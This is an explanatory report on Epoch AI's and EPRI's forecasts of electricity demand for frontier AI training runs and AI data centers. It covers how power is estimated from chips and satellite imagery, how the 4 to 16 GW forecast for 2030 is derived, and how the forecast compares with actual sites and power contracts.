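# Epoch AI's projections of power demand for frontier AI training and data centers

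## What Epoch AI measures and how it estimates power

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that studies how AI is developing, mainly by collecting data on AI models, chips and data centers and extrapolating the trends. It raises money through donations and commissioned projects. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit energy research organization, commissioned the white paper *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), which Joshua You and David Owen of Epoch wrote. *Scaling Intelligence* contains Epoch's main forecast, that the largest single training run will need 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW) of power by 2030. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

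A training run is the computation that produces one AI model. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model, meaning one of the largest of its time, takes around 10^26 operations. To finish in months rather than centuries, developers run hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. The chips all work on the same model and must constantly exchange results, so operators pack them close together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single Nvidia cabinet of 72 chips, little more than two meters tall, uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. This concentrates a very large electrical load at one point on the grid. The Memphis cluster that xAI built to train its Grok 3 model drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

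### Runs, sites and the total

Reports on AI and electricity often confuse three quantities. The peak power of a training run is the most power that the hardware used to train one model can draw, including cooling and other supporting equipment. The capacity of a data center is the most power that one site can draw for any purpose. The total capacity of all AI data centers is the sum across all sites, companies and purposes. These quantities differ by orders of magnitude. The largest training run on record needed between 0.1 and 0.15 GW, the largest known site now has a little over 1 GW of capacity for its computers alone, and all AI data centers together had about 30 GW in late 2025.

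A campus's power capacity can therefore differ from the power demand of any one training run. Companies may build more than any planned run requires to keep the option of a larger one open. Amazon's planned campus of roughly 2 GW for the AI developer Anthropic could support one enormous run, but EPRI notes that Amazon may use it for smaller models, or for inference (running finished models for users), if training at that scale proves unnecessary. Owners also move a cluster to other work when a run ends, because chips are too expensive to leave idle. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus, the Memphis site where xAI trained Grok 3. At the three developers that Ostrovsky compares, final training runs account for an estimated quarter or less of spending on research and development compute, and experiments and abandoned models take much of the rest.

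A single training run can also span several sites. Usually, each site processes its share of a batch of training data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then exchange these changes over fiber-optic cable and update their copies of the model together before starting the next batch. Google trained Gemini 1.5 across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a test in which Nvidia trained a model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Developers still prefer a single site when they can get one, because long network links add points of failure and engineering work. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and stand within roughly 10 km of each other, whether or not a network joins them.

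### Capacity, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy. Grok 3 may have taken about 120 days to train, and a cluster drawing 150 MW continuously for that long would use 0.43 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. Epoch AI estimates that a data center's load factor, its average draw as a share of capacity, is typically 60–80% because hardware is sometimes idle or under maintenance. At 70%, the same cluster would use about 0.3 TWh over the 120 days. Utilities need to know a site's capacity so that they can meet its peak demand, while fuel use and emissions depend on the energy it uses. Epoch's forecasts for training runs are of capacity.

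Epoch also distinguishes IT power from facility power. IT power is the capacity that the computing equipment (chips, servers and network switches) needs. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is usually 20–50% higher. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Ordinary PUE averages this ratio over a period such as a year and tends to be slightly lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. When Epoch has no better information about a site, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that own computing at very large scale) and 1.4 for everyone else.

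Companies do not consistently state whether they are reporting IT power or facility power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that its developer reports as 1.4 GW. That figure is IT power, and Epoch estimates facility power at about 2 GW, including the cooling needed for a Texas summer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave facility power when the site database launched, but the database now leads with IT power. Comparing a 2025 entry with a 2026 entry without converting would therefore make an unchanged site's power appear to fall by about a quarter.

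### Estimating a run from its chips

Epoch estimates a training run's power demand from its hardware because outsiders cannot measure it directly. The Nvidia H100, the chip that xAI used for Grok 3, has a thermal design power of 700 W. This is the heat its cooling must handle, and it approximates the chip's maximum sustained draw. A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, networking and fans. Additional overhead in larger clusters raises this to about 1,500 W per chip. xAI used at least 100,000 H100s. At 1,500 W each, 100,000 chips need 150 MW, which matches the peak capacity of xAI's Colossus at the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and probably trained on 25,000 chips of an older type, EPRI gives 22 MW. Peak power therefore rose about sevenfold in the two years between the releases.

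Epoch's database of AI models uses a simpler calculation, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out:

Training power = PUE × server overhead × power per chip × number of chips

The server overhead is 1.82, which is the server's 10.2 kW divided by the combined power of its eight 700 W chips. The PUE is 1.08 for models published in 2025, which Epoch derives from Google's unusually efficient data centers. The estimates Epoch AI lists here are lower, at about 110 MW for Grok 3 and about 19 MW for GPT-4. The smaller overhead explains only part of the difference for Grok 3, because 100,000 H100s would still need 138 MW at 1,376 W per chip. The 110 MW figure corresponds to about 80,000 chips.

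Epoch AI uses different factors for whole sites, based on Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by a peak PUE of 1.4, for a total of 2.44. By this estimate, the chips account for about 40% of a data center's power.

| What Epoch is estimating | Overhead factors | Facility power per watt of chip rating |
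|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, in the white paper | 1.82 (server) × 1.18 (all else) | 2.14 |
| Runs in the model database, 2025 | 1.82 (server) × 1.08 (PUE) | 1.97 |
| Hyperscalers' sites | 1.74 (server and other IT) × 1.2 (peak PUE) | 2.09 |
| Other companies' sites | 1.74 (server and other IT) × 1.4 (peak PUE) | 2.44 |

The choice of factors can therefore change an estimate by about a quarter. The power needed for frontier runs has roughly doubled every year, so an error of that size equals about four months of growth. That is tolerable in a forecast to 2030 but matters much more when sizing a substation.

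All of these figures also rest on manufacturers' ratings, and real hardware may draw less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server with eight H100s drew at most 8.4 kW even in a stress test, 18% below its 10.2 kW rating. If the servers in Memphis behaved the same way, the Grok 3 cluster peaked closer to 125 MW. The 150 MW figure is best read as the power the site had to be able to supply.

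### Estimating a site from the outside

Large data centers are easier to study than training runs because they have to expel their heat outdoors. Epoch's analysts buy satellite images and look for cooling units (rectangular boxes with fans on top), rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then search local permit databases. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak load, although this is less reliable for the largest AI sites. Company statements provide some of the missing details, and drone footage can help show whether a building is running.

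Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two formulas for turning this evidence into IT power. The first starts from cooling:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch estimates the capacity of each unit from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The division by cooling overhead is necessary because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. The second formula starts from chips, and Epoch trusts it more but can use it less often:

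IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

IT overhead is the same 1.14 as before. In either case, multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives facility power.

Stargate Abilene, an eight-building campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, shows how Epoch chooses among conflicting estimates. Epoch had six sources for the campus's capacity, some of them direct reports and others outputs of the two models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch chose 147 MW, near the bottom of that range, because it judged this value the most trustworthy and consistent, rather than averaging the six. The campus therefore needs about 1.2 GW in total, whereas it would need 1.5 GW at the highest estimate.

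Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts IT power at 103 MW per building and 824 MW for the campus. The chip count supports this. The builder, Crusoe, has disclosed 50,000 Nvidia chips per building, so 103 MW works out to 2,060 W per chip. Dividing by the 1.14 overhead factor leaves about 1,800 W of server power per chip, or 130 kW for a cabinet of 72, which is plausible for equipment known to use more than 100 kW. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. However, Crusoe had already reported the 103 MW figure, so Oracle's statement confirms the companies' number but is not a blind test of the cooling model.

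Epoch AI reports that 80% of the IT power estimates from its cooling model should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the model estimates 100 MW, there is thus an 80% chance that the true figure is between roughly 70 and 140 MW. Where Epoch had another reference value for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. In the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, the predictions were nearly identical to it. One was a Google building in Omaha, where the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers and a permit specified almost the same amount. These comparisons make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, since Epoch tuned it partly on the same reference data. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

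The largest error Epoch describes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Its analysts mistook the units at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat than similar-looking air-cooled equipment, so the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW. They rejected the figure as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The model also cannot handle the standard Amazon data center, because it has no obvious cooling fans outside.

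### The missing runs

The chip-based method for estimating a training run's power requires data on which chips the developer used and how many, which developers increasingly do not disclose. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of the training hardware for at least 40% of top models. Epoch's database records the hardware for only 38% of closed models, which developers do not release for download.

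Epoch AI's collection covers more than 1,000 notable models, but its published analysis of power trends has estimates for only 211, of which 45 were frontier models at release. The most recent of those 45 dates from April 2025. Some of the entries are also uncertain. Epoch AI rates its estimate of GPT-4's training compute as "speculative", its lowest grade, because the hardware and duration come from secondhand reports. The estimate's 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction. The power estimate for GPT-4 depends on the same hardware reports. The data also lag behind current training runs, because developers rarely announce when a run begins and a model enters the data only after publication.

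Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* plots the power draw of the largest run in Epoch's database month by month. In August 2026 the record was still just over 100 MW. The chart would not include a larger run whose developer disclosed no hardware, so the unchanged record does not show that training power has plateaued.

The record of buildings is far more current than the record of training runs, but it is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its site database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Small sites are the most likely to be missed. Better coverage of buildings would not by itself fill the gaps in the record of training runs, because satellite images show a site's chillers but not its workload, and the contracts under which AI developers rent computing are often secret. A campus's capacity limits how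 much power a run confined to it could draw, but does not show whether such a run took place.

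## How the forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts for one training run is derived

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in its training run. It equals the cluster's power, multiplied by the operations its hardware performs per unit of energy, multiplied by the length of the run. A developer who wants more compute therefore needs more power, more efficient hardware or more time. Rearranging these terms gives the growth formula that EPRI uses:

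Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run duration × growth in energy efficiency)

Each term is an annual multiple, so 1.26 means an increase of 26% a year. For the recent past, EPRI assumes that compute quadrupled each year while runs became 26% longer and hardware 40% more efficient:

4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27

By this calculation, the power of frontier runs should have grown by a factor of 2.27 a year. Epoch AI's trend for the estimated power of the five largest models at each date gives 2.2, and its trend for the ten largest gives about 2.1. This agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because EPRI could have chosen other inputs. The 26% figure for duration covers notable models of all sizes since 2010. Among the ten largest, runs have lengthened by about 50% a year since 2018, and with that figure the formula gives 1.9. Changing only efficiency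 growth, to EPRI's lower estimate of 26%, gives 2.5. The formula explains why power roughly doubled each year but cannot give a more precise rate.

### The inputs and the simulation

For the years to 2030, EPRI keeps the compute trend, raises the efficiency trend somewhat and lowers the duration trend sharply.

| Driver | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 times, centered on 4.2 |
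| Energy efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Run duration | 26–50% | 10–20% |

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the drivers by drawing a random value for each, applying the formula, and repeating this many times to build a distribution of results. Median growth is 2.6 times a year, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.2 and 2.9. The middle values of the drivers give the same median, since 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) is about 2.6. If every driver were at the end of its range that gives the lowest power growth, the formula would give 2.0, and at the opposite ends it would give 3.3. The simulated range is narrower because independent random draws seldom all fall near those ends.

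That range leaves out a good deal of uncertainty. The interval of 3.6 to 4.9 reflects how precisely Epoch can measure the past trend in compute, but doesn't account for the chance that the trend breaks. EPRI calls the extrapolation a simplification for this reason. It also describes its efficiency figures as plausible scenarios rather than bounds.

### From growth rates to gigawatts

The forecast starts from a line that Epoch fitted to the training power of the five largest models at each date for which it had data, because record-setting runs alone are too few to support a reliable trend. Epoch then raised the line by 0.84 standard deviations, to the 80th percentile of the scatter, to approximate the run that used the most power. The raised line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025, roughly half of what the Grok 3 cluster could draw.

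| Growth per year | Multiple after five years | From 80 MW | From 100 MW | From 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 52 | 4.1 GW | 5.2 GW | 7.7 GW |
| 2.6 times | 119 | 9.5 GW | 11.9 GW | 17.8 GW |
| 2.9 times | 205 | 16.4 GW | 20.5 GW | 30.8 GW |

Only the 80 MW baseline, which appears in an appendix, reproduces the published range of 4 to 16 GW. EPRI's main text gives the baseline as "around 100 MW", which would lead to 5 to 21 GW. The calculation covers five years of growth, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. Another year at the same rates would raise the range to 9 to 48 GW.

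In its key findings, EPRI states that a single training run will exceed 4 GW by 2030, which is the low end of the forecast. The median growth rate implies more than twice as much. Emphasizing the low end is defensible because the model does not include limits on supplying power to a site, and EPRI considers the higher growth rates less achievable.

### Will compute keep growing fourfold?

Training compute has grown steadily since 2018, by a factor of about 4.2 a year, even as the field moved from image recognition to language models. Growth was faster before then. Grok 3 took about 20 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, which was released just under two years earlier. Developers keep paying for such increases because of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as training compute rises.

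Cost is the most obvious obstacle. EPRI cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that the cost of training a frontier model rises by a factor of 2.4 each year. The Memphis cluster already cost about $7 billion, so a few more years at that rate would put a single cluster in the hundreds of billions. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a steeper rise of 3.5 times a year. EPRI accepts that fourfold growth must end, "almost certainly by the 2030s", but treats the timing as uncertain.

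Better algorithms might remove the need for so much compute, but EPRI says past improvements did not slow the growth in total compute. By early 2025, the compute needed for a given result had been falling each year to about a third of the previous year's level, and developers used the savings to train better models. That year the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew wide attention with a model that matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B after about a tenth of the training compute, on a cluster that used around 3 MW. Every US hyperscaler announced large increases in AI investment for 2025 after DeepSeek's success.

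Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, pose a more serious difficulty. They benefit from extra computation when in use, and they changed how developers train models. Most training compute used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Post-training, which refines the model afterwards, used about a hundredth as much. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new post-training methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. As an illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million and $2 million.

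OpenAI appears to have made this trade. Epoch's figures, republished in *Power & grid demand*, put GPT-4.5 at about 4×10^26 operations and GPT-5, released later the same year, at about 6×10^25, less than a sixth as many. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the earlier pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation. Epoch AI regards the drop as temporary, because expanding post-training added little compute only while it was a small part of the total. At the pace of 2025, post-training would soon need nearly as much compute as pretraining. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

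The public record has not yet confirmed the slower growth that the forecast assumes. Epoch AI still reports that the compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the forecast uses a factor of 4.2. With 5 instead, and the middle values of the other drivers, the forecast would be about 21 GW. In September 2026, however, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 operations. At fivefold growth, a run of about 2.5×10^27 operations would have followed within a year. Developers may have carried out such runs without disclosing enough to show it. The fivefold figure is poor evidence about 2026 itself, because a line fitted to six years of data barely changes when the last year has few data points.

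Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data center takes one to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Current trends imply a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but these delays would push it to around 2035.

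Training runs can exceed this limit for a while by taking a larger share of existing compute. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to the final runs of released models. Developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, and by late 2026 Anthropic's compute spending was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. The computing power of newly sold chips was growing only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI has pointed out that once the leading developers hold most of the supply, their growth has to fall toward that rate. If a cluster's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, its electricity demand would grow only about 1.8-fold.

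### How fast will efficiency improve?

EPRI uses two estimates of how fast chips become more energy-efficient. Hobbhahn and colleagues (2023) found that operations per watt rose 26% a year across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023. Among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, the rate is 40%, but with so few chips the uncertainty interval runs from 30% to 60%. The first estimate is more statistically reliable, but the nine AI chips better represent what frontier developers buy. EPRI averages the two to get 33%, which it uses for its low scenario. Improvements in newer chips vary too much to show which estimate is right. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100 of two years before, or 27% a year, whereas Google's sixth-generation chip improved on an earlier model by 67% in little more than a year.

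The high scenario also assumes a switch from the 16-bit numbers most developers had used for training to less precise 8-bit numbers, which in principle let a chip do twice as many operations per watt. EPRI spreads that doubling over five years, which raises the annual efficiency gain from 33% to 52%. With the other drivers at their middle values, this assumption roughly halves the power needed in 2030, from about 12.5 GW to about 6.4 GW. The full gain may not materialize, because low precision can harm training or leave chips less fully used. Developers could also use the extra speed to do more training on the same number of chips, in which case power would not fall.

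Past gains offer some support for assuming even faster improvement. Epoch AI attributes a 12-fold gain over ten years to hardware efficiency and a further 8-fold gain to lower-precision formats. Together these amount to 58% a year, above the top of EPRI's range. If that rate continued, the central forecast would fall to about 5 GW. But precision can only be reduced so far, so EPRI has reason to assume slower improvement.

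EPRI leaves other possible savings out of the model. Large runs typically achieve only 30–40% of their chips' theoretical speed, and better utilization would let a smaller cluster do the same work. But Epoch found no clear trend in utilization, and larger clusters make communication between chips harder. Better cooling would save less, since even a perfect system would save Google only about 9% of its power.

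### How long can a run last?

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and Meta trained Llama 3 405B for about 90. If training runs started at 100 days and grew 26% longer each year, they would last 400 days after six years. Competition makes that unlikely, because a developer has nothing new to release during a year-long run, while its rivals release models every few months.

There is also an economic ceiling. A developer that starts a run early commits to the chips and methods of that date, and a rival that waits can start with better ones and still finish on the same day. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) calculated that runs longer than 14 to 15 months lose out in this way. Epoch AI has since cut the figure to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2, because it now estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year. Hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year,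 so each year of delay multiplies what a day of training achieves by 3 × 1.35, or 4.05. For a fixed finishing date, a run of T years then achieves an amount proportional to:

T ÷ 4.05^T

This is largest when T equals 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months.

EPRI's middle assumption, that training runs lengthen 15% a year, leads to runs of about 200 days by 2030, well below the ceiling on run length. In the newer estimate, runs lengthen 40% a year and reach the ceiling around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Growth of 40% a year until May 2027 and none afterwards averages about 17% a year from 2025 to 2030, which is within EPRI's range. The newer estimate would therefore barely change the total for 2030, but with the other drivers at their middle values, power would grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year until 2027 and about 3 a year after that.

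### When one factor changes another

The formula treats the three drivers as independent, but EPRI acknowledges that they are not. Duration is a component of compute. Epoch attributes about a third of past compute growth to longer runs, so when runs stop lengthening, developers have to either expand clusters faster or accept slower growth in compute. The simulation assumes that they expand them faster, which is the main reason it forecasts faster growth in power than the historical trend.

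If power has been growing 2.2 times a year and annual growth in training duration falls from 26% to 10%, developers would have to raise power growth to about 2.5 times a year to keep compute on trend. If they kept expanding clusters at the old rate, compute growth would fall from 4.2 to about 3.7 times a year. EPRI considers the assumption of unchanged compute growth debatable when duration grows by only 10%, and safer when it grows by 20%. The upper end of the forecast depends on the 10% case.

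Similarly, more efficient chips reduce a run's power demand only if the developer keeps its compute target fixed. When electricity is the limiting resource, the developer is more likely to use all the available power to train a larger model. In defense of the formula, EPRI points out that compute growth stayed near fourfold through many changes in the industry. Better chips alone are also not enough for a larger run, which needs more data and preliminary experiments.

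EPRI also extrapolates the growth in power directly, at 2.2 times a year, to avoid relying on this argument. This projection assumes only that developers keep expanding their clusters as they have since 2018, whatever happens to duration and efficiency. It gives 4.1 GW, the same as the low end of the simulation. With the middle values for efficiency and duration, this growth implies that compute grows about 3.6 times a year, so the 4.1 GW figure allows for a moderate slowdown in compute growth.

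However, the direct projection does not account for a slowdown in the growth of the clusters themselves, and its 4 GW figure is a central estimate of the historical trend, so actual demand could be lower. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate of the five largest models is 1.9 to 2.4. At 1.9, the largest run in 2030 would need about 2 GW.

### The evidence from supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures growth in clusters instead of models. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Power requirements doubled about every year, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.2 times. The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had grown to 200,000 chips and 300 MW since the training of Grok 3.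 If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 GW of power and two million chips, and its hardware will cost $200 billion.

The supercomputer projection falls close to the middle of Epoch's range for training runs, despite its slower growth, because it starts from 300 MW, 3.75 times the 80 MW baseline. The training forecast grows 2.6 times a year rather than 2, which offsets a factor of about 3.7 over five years, so the two projections happen to meet around 2030. Five doublings of 300 MW come to 9.6 GW, compared with 9.5 GW for the central training forecast. The supercomputer projection starts higher because clusters are larger than any one run requires. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

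The agreement between the totals is therefore weaker support than it appears. The studies also share data, and three of the supercomputer study's four authors had Epoch affiliations. That study's dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and includes government machines built for science. The performance of leading government and academic systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for companies' systems, so the overall trend is probably slower than the one that matters for frontier training.

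The study found that performance per watt, including cooling, improved 34% a year, almost exactly the rate in EPRI's low scenario. However, the two power growth rates that EPRI derives from the supercomputer data, 1.95 and 1.88 times a year, are both below 2.2, the bottom of its own range. Applied to the 80 MW baseline, they would put the largest training run at about 2 GW in 2030.

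## How the forecast compares with data centers and power deals

The first years of the forecast, which runs to 2030, can already be checked against data centers that companies have built or started building. If the 80 MW baseline grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year, the largest training run will need about 0.4 to 0.7 GW at the start of 2027 and 0.9 to 2 GW a year later. Each of the five largest AI sites could already power a run of about 0.7 GW, the top of the 2027 range.

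| Site | IT power, late November 2026 | Approximate facility power | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1.7 GW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | 824 MW, now complete |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 0.8 GW | 1,022 MW in 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW | No increase listed |

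The current figures come from Epoch AI. The facility figures use its default peak PUE values, except at Abilene, for which Epoch has a separate estimate. The ranking changes quickly. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at only 946 MW. The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling.

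A campus the size of Colossus 2 can support a large training run, but that doesn't prove one took place. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users: Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor, and SpaceXAI, the former xAI. SpaceXAI added the chips in blocks, first two clusters of about 110,000 each and then at least 220,000 more. The last block has over 400 MW of server power, or roughly 640 MW with networking and cooling. A developer could therefore use that block alone for the training run forecast for early 2027, or divide it between experiments and customer requests.

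### Growth in the record site

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. For computing capacity, Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found a doubling time of 7 months. The equivalent annual multiples are:

Power: 2^(12/10) = 2.3

Computing capacity: 2^(12/7) = 3.3

Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.43, so computing capacity per megawatt must have improved by about 43% a year. That is almost exactly the middle of the efficiency range in the forecast for training runs.

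The match is less reassuring than it looks because different companies, with different chips, held the record at different times. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, the first record holder in both series, had only about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Comparing sites with the same owner avoids this problem. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2024, and Colossus 2 has about 1,180 now, an improvement of only 25% a year. If efficiency improved that slowly everywhere, the forecast's central estimate of power growth would rise from 2.6 to 2.9 times a year.

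Both trends also rest on few observations. The power trend uses six records, and New Carlisle set two of them by exceeding its own earlier record. When Epoch varied the dates and sizes within their likely errors, growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year for power and from 2.3 to 5.1 times for computing capacity. At least one of the ten computing records now looks wrong. Epoch AI's June data put Prometheus at 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, but Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put the site at only 536,000 in October.

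Even so, the record has since stayed close to both lines. Extending them to late November gives about 1.4 GW of IT power and 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about a tenth less IT power than that and slightly more computing capacity, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

The power trend looks weaker after 2027. The three record sites planned for 2028 would have about half the power that the trend predicts, and a trend line whose slope can change between the built and planned sites grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year after the change. Epoch treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown. Its database includes only projects where construction has started, so it may miss a site that a fast builder has yet to begin, but planned sites also run late.

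### The five-site prediction

When Epoch AI launched its site database in November 2025, it predicted that five campuses would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026, and it gave a month for each. It called Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta, a borderline case. By early December 2026, three of the five had passed 1 GW, each two to four months later than predicted.

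| Site | Predicted month | Estimated month | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | March | 1.09 GW on March 23 |
| Colossus 2 | February | June | 1.3 GW on June 15 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March | Not reached | 0.76–0.89 GW |
| Prometheus | May | Not reached | 0.81–0.95 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July | About November | 1.2 GW around November 1 |

The table converts Epoch's newer IT figures to facility power. Without this conversion, only Colossus 2 and, from October, New Carlisle would count as having passed 1 GW. The two sites that fell short of 1 GW did so under either of Epoch's default peak PUE values.

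The two misses seem to have different causes. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists no planned increase beyond 636 MW of IT power, which suggests Epoch overestimated the site's final size. Meta is still expanding Prometheus, an improvised mix of weatherproof tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings, and Epoch has struggled to track its capacity. In its September data, Epoch put Prometheus at 562 MW in August and projected 785 MW by the end of October. The October page cut the current figure to 471 MW, and the late November figure was 676 MW.

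Some of the dates are estimates. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the March expansion from how long earlier buildings took. Abilene needs seven of its eight buildings to pass 1 GW, but Oracle gave no date for the last two, so Epoch inferred the November date from the pace of construction. Epoch normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and it considers a site's date accurate to within six months about 80% of the time. All three delays fall within that margin, but since they all run in the same direction, it would be reasonable to add a few months to Epoch's dates for 2027 and 2028.

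Delays at Fairwater Wisconsin support the same conclusion. In November 2025, Epoch expected the site's first phase to open in March 2026 and the full site to be operating by September 2027. The first phase opened in about April, and Epoch now expects the last to open in May 2028.

### Contracted power and announced power

A supply contract is better evidence of future capacity than a corporate target because it commits a particular generator or utility to deliver electricity. But even a firm contract can cover far more or less power than the site needs.

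According to Epoch AI, the utility Entergy planned three gas turbines with a combined capacity of 2,260 MW for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Epoch projects about 1,630 MW of IT power there in 2028, or 2.0 GW with cooling, so the turbines could cover the whole load with about 15% to spare. Losing one turbine would remove about 750 MW, so the campus still needs the grid as backup. The plans may have grown, as TensorFeed, a data aggregator and a weaker source, lists ten gas plants and up to 5 GW for the campus by 2030.

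In June 2025, Amazon agreed to buy 1,920 MW from the power company Talen, supplied by the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with deliveries reaching the full amount by 2032. Epoch's September data put the IT power of Amazon's Berwick campus, next to the plant, at 108 MW in August 2026 and 169 MW a year later. Most of the contracted power is therefore for buildings that do not yet exist, and Amazon may use some of it elsewhere in the state.

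xAI built its own supply first and relied on the grid less. The original Colossus started in 2024 with an 8 MW grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. For Colossus 2 the company put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts the gas plant at 1.2 GW. In June, Epoch calculated that the installed generation could support about 900 MW of IT power, close to the 946 MW it estimated for the site. The site has since grown by 300 MW, so SpaceXAI must have added generation, drawn more from the grid or run the site below its rated capacity.

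In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced plans to deploy 26 GW of chips over several years, with 10 GW from Nvidia, 6 GW from AMD and 10 GW from Broadcom. The deals do not include power plants, and some of the chips may be meant for sites that OpenAI had already announced.

Stargate is OpenAI's $500 billion program to build data centers with Oracle and SoftBank. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reported 7 GW of additional planned capacity over three years. In April 2026 Epoch AI reviewed all seven US sites and found development under way at each, but only 0.3 GW of the more than 9 GW of planned facility power was operating, all of it in Abilene. Epoch expected the five largest sites outside Abilene, which total about 8 GW, to be finished in the fourth quarter of 2028.

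The review also shows that outsiders can easily overestimate progress. Its first version, published on April 17, put Abilene at 0.6 GW because four buildings looked complete. Days later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch halved its estimate.

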